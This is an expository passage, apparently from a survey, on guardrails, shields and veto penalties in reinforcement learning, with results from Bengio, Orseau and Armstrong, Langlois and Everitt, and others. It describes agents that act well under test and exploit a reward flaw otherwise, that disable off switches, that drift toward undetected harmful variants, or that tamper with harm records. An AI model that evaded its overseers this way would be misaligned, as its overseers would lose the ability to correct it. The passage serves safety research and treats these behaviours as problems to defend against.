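The shield proofs assume that one model is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead start with many possible models, which they call theories. Each theory begins with a prior probability. Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the observations well and lowers that of the others, and the result is the *posterior*. Each theory also gives its own estimate of the chance that a proposed action will cause harm.

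Suppose an agent proposes to pay a new supplier, and the guardrail rejects any action with more than a 5 percent risk of harm.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is genuine | 70% | 0.1% |
| The invoice contains an error | 25% | 2% |
| The supplier is a fraud | 5% | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 3.6 percent, so a guardrail that used the average would approve the payment, which is a poor decision if the supplier is a fraud. Bengio and colleagues want an estimate at least as high as the risk under the true theory, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

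One of their results applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by that theory's estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.07, 0.5 and 3 percent, so it uses the fraud theory's estimate of 60 percent and rejects the payment. After enough data, the estimate it uses is never below the true risk. The proof does not specify how much data is enough.

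An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept. If α is 0.04, the guardrail keeps the fraud theory, because its 5 percent posterior is more than 4 percent of the total, and rejects the payment. If α is 0.1, it drops the fraud theory, the highest remaining estimate of harm is 2 percent, and it approves the payment.

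If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low while the agent operates. For 95 percent confidence and a true theory with a prior of 10 percent, α must be below 0.005. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, and so can only guess how small α needs to be. If nobody included the true theory, its prior is zero and the theorem does not apply.

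Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. They tested each guardrail over 10,000 runs of up to 25 pulls. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. For large α, it tended to underestimate the risk of levers that had a 50 percent chance of exploding. Its overestimates came mostly from safer levers, where they were less useful.

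The guardrail also depends on how people record harm. The theories "this action causes harm" and "this action leads to a record of harm" predict the same observations as long as the records are accurate, so data cannot distinguish them. An agent that could falsify the records might look safe under the second theory. If α is small enough, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until the records first become inaccurate. It can therefore block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

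### How small risks add up

The same experiment included a guardrail that used the true probability of an explosion for every lever. It still allowed many explosions because its limit of 10 percent applied to each pull separately. If every pull carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

For n independent actions that each carry a risk p, the chance of at least one harm is

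1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action carries an independent risk of 0.1 percent, the total risk over 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Keeping the total to 1 percent would require a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per action. With a gatekeeper that has a true guarantee, the risk per action is zero, so the total stays at zero however often the agent acts.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all 1,000 actions are safe or harmful depending on a single fact, such as whether a supplier is genuine, the total risk may be little more than 0.1 percent. Retries can instead raise the risk. If an agent can reword a rejected request ten times, and the gatekeeper has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each version, the agent gets through 65 percent of the time. And if training rewards the agent for getting through, its proposals will shift towards actions the gatekeeper wrongly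 approves, and an error rate measured beforehand will no longer apply. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### Learning from interruptions

Whether an agent learns to get around its veto layer depends partly on how its algorithm handles an override. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay in. The interruptions were meant only to keep the robot dry, but they also changed which task it prefers.

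An agent may also learn to seek interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if being switched off gives a total reward of zero, an agent that otherwise expects a negative total will do better by getting itself switched off. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if its choices approach those that would be best were it never interrupted again. Such an agent has no reason to seek or avoid interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to groups of agents, each of which can be interrupted separately.

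"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in the world. The data then look as if the agent had decided to follow a different policy for a while. Under this arrangement, the paper proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is not. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually comes next, which may be an interruption.

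A small example proves that Sarsa can learn to avoid interruptions. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by moving back and forth between two states. In the second state, an operator may force it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 if there are no interruptions. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the second state, while Q-learning still rates moving higher. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When the agent is interrupted, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

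### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis from interruptions to any arrangement that can change an agent's actions. It defines a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which is the standard model of reinforcement learning plus a function that gives the probability of each executed action, based on the state and the agent's whole policy. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can describe an overseer who tests the agent in one situation before trusting it in another.

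In an ordinary environment, the common learning objectives all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that they come apart when something modifies the actions:

- *Reward maximisation* compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. Evolution strategies work this way, making random changes to a policy and keeping those that score well. The result takes full account of the gatekeeper.
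- *Bellman optimality*, the objective behind Q-learning, values an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The gatekeeper appears nowhere in this equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without one.
- *Virtual policy value* uses the next action that the agent's own policy would choose. It leads to the same policy as Q-learning.
- *Empirical policy value* uses the next action that is actually executed, as ordinary Sarsa does. The agent takes account of future interventions but not of one that affects its current action. In some environments this objective has no solution.

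These differences determine how an agent might try to escape control. It could steer towards situations where the gatekeeper interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch, or it could adjust its behaviour so that the gatekeeper sees nothing wrong. Reward maximisation encourages both, empirical Sarsa encourages only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa encourage neither.

Langlois and Everitt tested this with an overseer who relies on a simulation. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in reality or in the simulation, and 10 percent of the time it ends up in the other. In each setting it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. If the agent enters reality, the overseer first runs its policy in the simulation. If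 the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer forces the real agent to abort, which earns −3.

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the test.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
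| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. The Q-learning agent tries to exploit the flaw every time and is caught every time it reaches reality. The empirical Sarsa agent avoids reality, where it would be stopped. The evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well under test and exploits the flaw otherwise. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable to the evolution strategy's agent, even though it earns far less, because its failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer.

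The number of vetoes can also be a misleading measure of a veto layer. The evolution strategy triggered none, yet it was the only one of the four that exploited the flaw in reality.

### Choosing which action to credit

In these tests, Q-learning received the executed action. When the overseer turned "exploit" into "abort", the −3 reward lowered the value of "abort" and left the value of "exploit" unchanged. If the training data stored the proposed action instead, the gatekeeper would become part of the environment, and the −3 would lower the value of "exploit". Whether the same algorithm learns from a veto therefore depends on which action the designer credits with the reward. The combined record credits both actions, so it loses the indifference that comes from crediting only the executed one.

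Two further tests, adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, show why neither choice is always right. In one, the agent may be stopped on the way to its goal unless it first makes a detour to a button that disables the off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore changes to their actions, so they cannot tell a supervisor's override from damage to themselves. They correctly left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

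The designer can separate the two cases by crediting the proposed action in the whisky case and the executed action in the off-switch case. Langlois and Everitt note that crediting the proposed action is possible only if the change to the action depends on what the policy would do in the current state. It would not work for the overseer in the simulation test, whose verdict depends on what the agent does elsewhere.

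Crediting the executed action gives the agent no reason to evade the gatekeeper, but the agent may keep proposing harmful actions forever. Crediting the proposed action, particularly with a penalty, discourages harmful proposals but also gives the agent a reason to avoid being checked. Crediting the executed action therefore suits a gatekeeper that will always be present and that the agent might be able to tamper with. Crediting the proposed action is better when the gatekeeper may later be removed and the agent cannot influence it.

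The convergence proofs for Q-learning also require the agent to execute every action infinitely often in every state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail, with a probability that falls towards zero slowly enough for learning to continue. A shield always blocks forbidden actions, so the convergence theorem cannot hold for them, and the agent's estimates of their values stay wherever they started.

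The theorems also do not cover policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. Orseau and Armstrong left methods that search directly for a policy as an open question. Langlois and Everitt tested one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a machine with three levers worth 1, 0 and −1. The machine tended to pull whichever levers the agent favoured least. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best lever and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst lever and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the best two levers and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored this modification of its actions nor learned to exploit it, and Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to later work.

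### How large a penalty must be to deter

Once a veto carries a penalty, the agent can avoid the penalty by behaving safely or by not being caught. Which of these pays better depends on five quantities. Let G be the value of a harmful action that gets through, S the value of the best safe action, F the value of the fallback after a veto, d the chance that the gatekeeper detects the harmful action, and P the penalty. The harmful action is then worth, on average,

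(1 − d)G + d(F − P)

The safe action is the better choice if this is less than S. Solving for P gives

P > [(1 − d)G + dF − S]/d

With G = 10, S = 6 and F = 5, the penalty must exceed (5 + 2.5 − 6)/0.5 = 3 if the gatekeeper catches half of all attempts. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed (9 + 0.5 − 6)/0.1 = 35, and if it catches one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 395. Above a detection rate of 80 percent, no penalty is needed, because the fallback is worth less than the safe action and the agent gets it so often that an attempt is worth less on average too.

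A harmful action usually comes in several variants, and the gatekeeper detects some more reliably than others. Suppose it catches one variant 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. If the agent tries both equally often at first, the gatekeeper catches half of the attempts, and the designer sets the penalty at 4, a little above the 3 that a 50 percent catch rate requires. The first variant is then worth 1.9 to the agent and the second 9.1, against 6 for the safe action, so the agent drops the first variant and settles on the second. The designer sees vetoes fall from one in two attempts to one in ten, which looks like success, although every attempt is still harmful.

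Setting the penalty for the hardest variant to detect would solve this if the gatekeeper never blocked harmless actions. With a false-block rate f, the safe action also carries some risk of the penalty, and the condition becomes

P > F + [(1 − d)G − (1 − f)S]/(d − f)

as long as d is greater than f. If the gatekeeper wrongly blocks 5 percent of safe actions and catches 10 percent of the harmful variant, the required penalty rises from 35 to 71. At that point both actions are worth only 2.4, and an agent with the option of doing nothing for 3 points would choose that. If the gatekeeper blocks the safe action as often as the harmful one, no penalty will work, because raising it makes both equally unattractive while the harmful action keeps its advantage when neither is blocked.

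The calculation assumes that the agent maximises its average reward and has had enough experience to learn the detection rates. In a short training run, the agent may never find the variant that earns the highest average reward. A more capable agent, or one trained for longer, is more likely to find it, so a penalty that works in early tests can fail later even if the gatekeeper hasn't changed.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

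Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment. If a system searches for the best way to reach a goal and its designers forbid the method it finds, the next best method is often a close variant that the ban doesn't cover.

His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for doing so, and it turns to cocaine. They ban every listed drug, and it considers inventing a new one. Further bans lead it to build another machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to plan an advertising campaign. Each patch seems to work until the AI can consider more options. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to correct, and it finds a method they never thought to forbid.

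Yudkowsky gives three conditions for expecting this pattern. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves some result, so blocking one method does not remove the reason for trying it. The range of possible actions must be too large for anyone to check every alternative to a forbidden one. And the AI must lack a complete account of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since a designer who forbids the centre square can check whether any other square serves the same purpose. The warehouse rover's acceleration also fails it, because one formula covers every value. A command line easily meets it, since it offers many ways to delete a file.

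In the penalty calculation, the nearest unblocked strategy is a variant with a high G and a very low d. The table of past mistakes that Shperberg and colleagues use is especially vulnerable to such variants, because it forbids only the exact action that went wrong in the exact state where it happened. Learned filters can have such gaps too, and an agent playing the video game Road Runner learned to get past one of these filters.

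Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose from a set of approved strategies rather than from anything not banned. A shield enforces this when it permits only verified actions, so it blocks a new variant of a harmful action even if nobody has banned that variant. This causes more false blocks, because nobody has yet approved most useful actions either. The approved categories can also be too broad. For example, a gatekeeper that allows all email to colleagues also allows the agent to ask a colleague to do something the agent is not allowed to do itself.

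Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied on the same page that the argument counts mainly against systems that maximise an explicit goal with improvised penalties for bad solutions. He thinks this design is so clearly unworkable that sensible developers are unlikely to build it, and he expects them to look for designs that do not maximise an explicit goal at all. Yudkowsky answered that they may really disagree about whether advanced agents will search a large range of options for the one that scores highest. He expects that they will, including agents meant to do only what their overseers would approve of.

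The results for Q-learning give Christiano's side some support, since they show that an agent can learn from reward without learning to evade its gatekeeper. But this works because Q-learning's calculations exclude the gatekeeper, which is no longer true when the agent is penalized for vetoes.

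## Simulation experiments on penalising blocked actions

The value of penalising blocked actions depends on whether the penalty helps the agent learn and on how the agent behaves once the veto layer is removed. Simulations can measure both, because a simulated crash does no real harm and experimenters can switch the veto layer off and count the failures.

### Fewer vetoes, though not with every algorithm

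Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking. In their main task, a simulated quadrotor drone that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They also used a task in which the agent had to keep a pendulum upright. They trained agents with continuous-action and discrete-action versions of PPO and with the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN, and repeated every set-up ten times.

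All the protected agents obeyed the safety rule throughout, and protection also helped most of them with the task. In the final quadrotor tests, unprotected agents trained with continuous PPO, TD3 or SAC had violation rates of about 95 percent and earned average rewards between −0.86 and −0.90. Protected agents using the same algorithms mostly earned between −0.15 and −0.45. Replacement did best on average.

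Averaged across the five algorithms, agents with a constant veto penalty earned the highest reward and triggered the fewest interventions, but individual results varied widely. The table gives the share of steps at which the gatekeeper changed a quadrotor agent's action after training, first for agents trained without a veto penalty and then for agents trained with one. Random replacement picks a safe action at random, and failsafe replacement uses a fixed safe controller.

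| Algorithm | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 23% → 10% | 27% → 8% | 47% → 44% |
| PPO, discrete | 2% → 0% | 41% → 1% | 46% → 2% |
| TD3 | 12% → 13% | 5% → 5% | 26% → 26% |
| SAC | 5% → 5% | 17% → 4% | 52% → 49% |

The penalty almost eliminated interventions for discrete PPO agents with failsafe replacement and raised their average reward from −0.34 to −0.19. For DQN agents with projection, it reduced the intervention rate from 12 percent to zero. It had little effect on TD3 agents.

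SAC agents under projection needed correction at about half of all steps with or without the penalty, compared with 5 percent under random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues noticed a side effect of projection that may explain this. Projection picks the closest safe action, which usually lies on the edge of the safe set and often leads to a state with few safe actions. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent has so few safe actions left that almost anything it proposes next is unsafe too.

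The PPO results also support the warning about storing actions that the policy did not choose. PPO agents that learned from the executed-action record under random replacement needed correction at 82 to 86 percent of steps. TD3 agents with the same record needed it at 7 percent, less often than with the naive record. PPO also performed poorly with the combined record, which changed the rover's choice fastest in the forklift example. With continuous actions and random replacement, PPO agents needed correction at 41 percent of steps with the combined record, against 10 percent with the penalty record.

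The pendulum task was too easy to separate the designs, since nearly all its agents ended with about the same reward and almost no interventions. More seriously, the final tests kept the filter on, so they measure dependence on it only indirectly. An agent that never triggers the filter would behave identically without it, at least in the situations tested, and discrete PPO with random replacement and a penalty came close to never triggering it. Without the filter, an agent that needs correction at 44 percent of steps would behave differently, but the intervention rate doesn't indicate whether it would wobble or crash.

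### With the protection switched off

Hamilton and colleagues directly measured how much agents depend on protection by testing them with and without it. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and ran each trained agent 100 times. The tasks were controlling a pendulum and docking one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft gets closer. Some agents trained without protection and were penalised for actual violations instead.

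The table shows the PPO results for two-dimensional docking. The gatekeeper here switched to a backup controller whenever the spacecraft was about to leave a safe region the designers had defined in advance.

| Training | Docked, protection on | Docked, protection off | Violations per attempt, protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No protection, violations penalised | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
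| Protection, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Protection, penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Protection, executed action stored | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Hamilton and colleagues test for dependence by checking whether an agent's score and success rate drop when the protection is turned off. By that test, the agents trained with protection and no penalty were independent, because they docked almost as often without it. But they also broke the safety rules in 155 of about 230 steps. They had learned to dock but not to obey the speed limit, which the gatekeeper had enforced during training. A measure of dependence therefore needs to count violations as well as successes.

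The penalty cut those violations to about one per attempt, although the penalty for vetoes may not explain the whole reduction. Penalised agents lost 0.001 for each intervention but at least 0.1 for each step above the maximum speed, and the speed penalty seems to have applied even with the protection on. The test scores included both penalties, and the unpenalised agents averaged −22.5 with the protection on. Their 242 interventions per attempt would account for a loss of only 0.24.

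Dependence was more obvious with a gatekeeper that had no predefined safe region and instead simulated the backup controller's path at each step. In two dimensions, switching this gatekeeper off cut the success rate from 92 to 34 percent for unpenalised agents and from 73 to 46 percent for penalised ones. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did about equally well either way, at 89 percent with protection and 92 percent without. Even in the affected groups, only some of the ten agents had become dependent, although they differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on their protection, and that a penalty makes this less likely.

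Which actions were recorded for learning also mattered on the pendulum task. PPO agents that learned from executed actions lasted the full 200 steps with protection but averaged 65 without it. SAC agents trained the same way lasted 200 steps in both tests, as expected of an off-policy algorithm.

Across all the tasks, penalising violations without any protection most consistently trained agents that could work alone. Combining protection with a penalty came second and often did better with PPO. The first method is suitable only when violations during training do no harm.

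Hamilton and colleagues also compared two kinds of gatekeeper. One intervened only at the last moment, by handing control to a backup controller, and the other made the smallest possible correction (projection). Agents learned better from the first. The researchers suggest that late intervention lets the agent explore more widely, while small corrections near the boundary produce many near-identical examples. Together with the benchmark results, this is evidence against projection as a training method.

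### Penalising every blocked move in a game

An agent trained with an ordinary veto penalty gets feedback only on actions it proposed. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested feedback that also covers actions the agent did not propose, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake moves along corridors and chooses a direction at every crossing. It wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by making the other snake crash.

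While the snake is travelling down a corridor, the shield evaluates the exits from the next crossing. For each exit, it computes the chance of a collision within a fixed number of moves if the snake plays as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks every exit whose risk is above a threshold. Looking up to 17 moves ahead took less than a second. For a similar game, computing a shield in advance for every position had taken about six hours to look only 10 moves ahead. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of moves considered, so the method suits settings where there is some time between decisions.

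An "uninformed" shield only removes the blocked exits. An "informed" shield also deducts 100 points from the agent's reward for each one, including exits the agent would never have chosen. Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents with rewards that encouraged them to cut off their opponent, a risky way to play. The penalty for losing a game was 100 points, the same as for one blocked exit. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

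| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Uninformed shield, blocking risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, blocking risks above 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, blocking risks above 50% | 741 | 925 |

The uninformed agents had not learned to avoid collisions, and they had 208 fewer wins once the shield was removed. With the strict informed shield, the penalty reduced that loss to 143 wins, so the agent clearly learned something from it. But the agent that had never had a shield lost only 43, and it did better than all the others when they played without a shield.

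Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed agents learned less because they were penalised for moves that might lead to a collision, not for the collision itself. A crash shows an agent which position was fatal, but an agent penalised for entering a corridor has to work out why that was dangerous, when the danger may be several moves away and depends on what the other snake does.

In a second version of the game, the rewards favoured eating apples and keeping away from the opponent. The strict informed shield led to considerably fewer collisions than the uninformed one, but the informed shield with the 50 percent threshold did not. A shield that blocks only extreme risks gives the agent little information about ordinary ones. However, by blocking every slightly risky exit, the strict shield also kept the snake away from apples and gave the opponent time to eat its own.

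With the shield on, the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, a range small enough to be due to chance. So if a shield will always be present and a good simulator is available, training without the shield and adding it afterwards may work as well as training with it. But a simpler learning agent in the same study won 96 of 100 games when it trained and played with the shield, while a version trained without one won 54.

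### How heavy the penalty should be

Unlike the Snake and docking experiments, the one by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the size of the penalty. A simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. At each of the 250 control steps it earned up to 1 point, depending on how close it was to the track. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the track, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them.

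The filtered agents trained with a projection filter that planned 20 steps ahead. They started every attempt in a state that the filter could keep safe, and they received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. Other agents trained without the filter, and some of these received a constant penalty for each actual violation. The researchers trained five agents with PPO for each setting and tested them with and without the filter. The last column of the table shows how abruptly the rotor commands changed.

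| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

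With the filter on, the correction weight made little difference. Returns for weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 were within 4 points of each other, while individual tests typically varied by about 14. Without the filter, performance depended heavily on the weight. At 0.1, the drone earned about as much as it would from 11 steps of perfect tracking, while at 10 it flew as well as it did with the filter. A developer who tested only with the filter on would have seen no reason to prefer 10 and might have chosen 1, which had the highest return in those tests but left the drone almost helpless without the filter.

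The heavier weights did not fully solve the problem. At a weight of 10, the return without the filter varied by about 50 points between tests, so some flights still went badly wrong. At 100 the agent was steadier, but its return was about 12 points lower than with the best setting. Every agent, however it was trained, broke the limits when it flew without the filter, though larger penalties reduced the violations. In this experiment, a strong penalty let the drone perform well without the filter but only partly reduced its need for the filter to stay safe.

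Agents trained without the filter, by contrast, earned more when tested without it, because they could follow the track past the position limits. During training, they broke the limits in 82.8 percent of steps, or 67 percent with the most effective violation penalty. With the filter, the figure was about 0.2 percent and practically the same at every correction weight, so the filter and the safe starting states prevented the violations, not the correction penalty. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find a solution.

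Penalising violations worked much better for Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft than for the drone, probably because the tasks differ. A spacecraft that obeys the speed limit still reaches the dock but takes longer. The drone has to follow a track that runs outside its limits, so it loses reward on every lap by obeying them. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried violation penalties above 1, the agents failed to learn the task at all.

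Agents trained with the filter also needed fewer steps to learn. The fastest filtered agents, which had a correction weight of 10, reached 80 percent of their final return in a seventh of the steps that the fastest unfiltered agents needed. Each step took about five times as long to compute because the filter had to solve a planning problem. This trade-off is more worthwhile on a physical machine, where every trial takes time and causes wear, than in a fast simulation.

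### Chattering

The abruptness figures measure a problem called *chattering*, in which an agent repeatedly proposes actions that would break a limit and the filter repeatedly overrides them. Suppose the warehouse rover has a speed limit of 2 metres per second and always proposes full acceleration. At the limit, the gatekeeper rejects the proposal and brakes for half a second, which slows the rover to 1.5. Accelerating is safe again, so the gatekeeper allows it, and the rover returns to 2. The rover keeps lurching between full acceleration and full braking, averaging 1.75 metres per second, when it could have travelled smoothly at 2.

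The cycle comes from designing the agent and the gatekeeper separately. The agent would be right to accelerate if there were no limit, and the gatekeeper is right to stop it. Projection would hold the rover steady at the limit, but on a machine with more complicated dynamics, a filter that makes the smallest correction can still chatter. The smallest correction now may lead to a state that needs a large one a moment later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced chattering in their tests by having the filter evaluate its corrections over two steps instead of one.

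A penalty can make behaviour less abrupt by discouraging the agent from proposing unsafe actions. As the weight on the correction penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, abruptness fell from 9.4 to 3.0. A penalty for actual violations also reduced it, to 3.2, in agents that had never trained with the filter. Smoothness alone is therefore a good reason to penalise unsafe proposals, even when the filter will stay on permanently and the agent's dependence on it is acceptable.

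### Safe in training, unsafe afterwards

The drone's designers assumed that the filter would remain, whereas Wagener and colleagues designed their method, SAILR, for agents that will eventually work without one. SAILR records each intervention as the end of the attempt and applies a penalty.

SAILR's gatekeeper estimates the chance of eventual failure after the proposed action and the chance if the backup policy took over immediately. It intervenes only if the first exceeds the second by more than a margin η. Suppose the backup would fail 40 percent of the time from the current state. A fixed risk limit of 5 percent would needlessly block every action there. With a margin of 2 percentage points, SAILR would allow an action with a 41 percent risk, because switching to the backup would hardly help.

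The full version of their safety bound shows how the margin and the size of the penalty affect the finished agent. If K is the penalty for an intervention and ε is again the shortfall in training, then without the gatekeeper

chance of failure ≤ estimated risk of the backup + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε/K

Here σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. With γ = 0.99, even a margin of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound, because small allowances accumulate over many steps. A larger penalty K shrinks the last term, so an ε of 1, which made the simpler bound worthless, adds only 0.01 when K is 100.

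Raising the penalty K raises the limit on lost reward, which is (K + 1/(1 − γ)) × p + ε, where p is the chance that the gatekeeper would have interrupted the policy used for comparison. If p is 1 percent, raising K from 1 to 100 increases the first term from about 1 point to 2. A heavier penalty may also make training harder and so increase ε. The drone results fit this trade-off, since the heavier correction weights gave far better returns without the filter and slightly worse ones with it.

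Wagener and colleagues also prove that with any penalty above zero, the best policy never triggers the gatekeeper, provided that the gatekeeper permits at least one action in every state. If some states have no permitted action, the proof fails, and the agent may do best by collecting reward on the way to such a state and accepting the penalty when it arrives.

In one experiment by Wagener and colleagues, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed, and one part of its body had to stay within a range of heights. A simple gatekeeper predicted the height after each proposed action and reset the robot if that height was too close to a limit. The agents never broke the height rule during training but consistently broke it once the gatekeeper was removed. The researchers think the likely cause is that the gatekeeper sometimes left no permitted action. By the time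 a one-step prediction shows a problem, the body may be moving too fast for any action to keep it within range. During training, the reset kept the body within range in these cases, but the agent could not reset itself.

A second gatekeeper planned several steps ahead, so it could intervene while the agent still had safe options. Agents trained with it stayed safe after it was removed. Both gatekeepers allowed far fewer violations during training than the constrained-learning methods used for comparison, and the final agents ran about as well as those trained with one of these methods, constrained policy optimization. The experiment shows that an absence of violations during training is no evidence that the agent has learned to be safe. It doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the methods also differed in whether they blocked unsafe actions and in when they ended an attempt.

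### From exact models to real machines

In small tasks, researchers can change the penalty or remove the filter while holding everything else constant, but they do not always do so. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, they found that some comparisons gave the protected agents easier starting positions or tuned only the new method. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for these differences. Many studies had also reported only one training run, which is not enough when the random seed can determine whether an agent becomes dependent on the filter.

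A more serious limitation is that the gatekeepers in these experiments were unusually good. The pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, and even the simulated drone's is only twelve numbers, so researchers can write down how the machine moves and calculate what is safe. Such a gatekeeper misses almost no harmful actions, so a drop in vetoes means the agent is proposing safer actions. None of these experiments tests what a penalty teaches an agent when its gatekeeper misses some harmful actions.

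Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably apply to real machines, because engineers often describe a complicated machine with a simple model and treat the differences as disturbances. But they report that one step in calculating safe actions requires too much computation for systems with more dimensions.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues went beyond exact models in an experiment with a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0. They trained its controllers in a noisy simulation with varying dynamics, and the filter used a simplified model. Because of outliers, they set the filter's allowance for error below the largest error they had measured. This time the correction weight did seem to affect violations in training, which fell from 11.9 percent of steps at a weight of 0.1 to 6.3 percent at 1 and 2.7 percent at 10. The results varied widely between runs, so the trend is uncertain, but it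 is plausible because an agent that proposes fewer unsafe actions gives an imperfect filter fewer chances to fail.

The final performance results were more modest in the real flights, which kept the filter on. Out of a possible 375 points, agents trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 263.5, and the best agents trained with the filter averaged 316.1. Agents trained without the filter but penalised 1 point for each violation reached 311.7 and flew more smoothly than any agents trained with the filter.

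## Experiments with filters built from human and moral judgement

A gatekeeper for a drone can calculate what is safe from the equations of flight, but no equation defines theft or cruelty. A designer who sees the agent's world only as pixels may also be unable to write one for a fatal mistake. In these cases, the designer can train a classifier to imitate people's judgements, or write down norms for a program to apply.

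### Training a Blocker from human vetoes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried the first approach on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn each game without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. A catastrophe here meant an action that a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so they picked an outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching the Coyote that chases the player.

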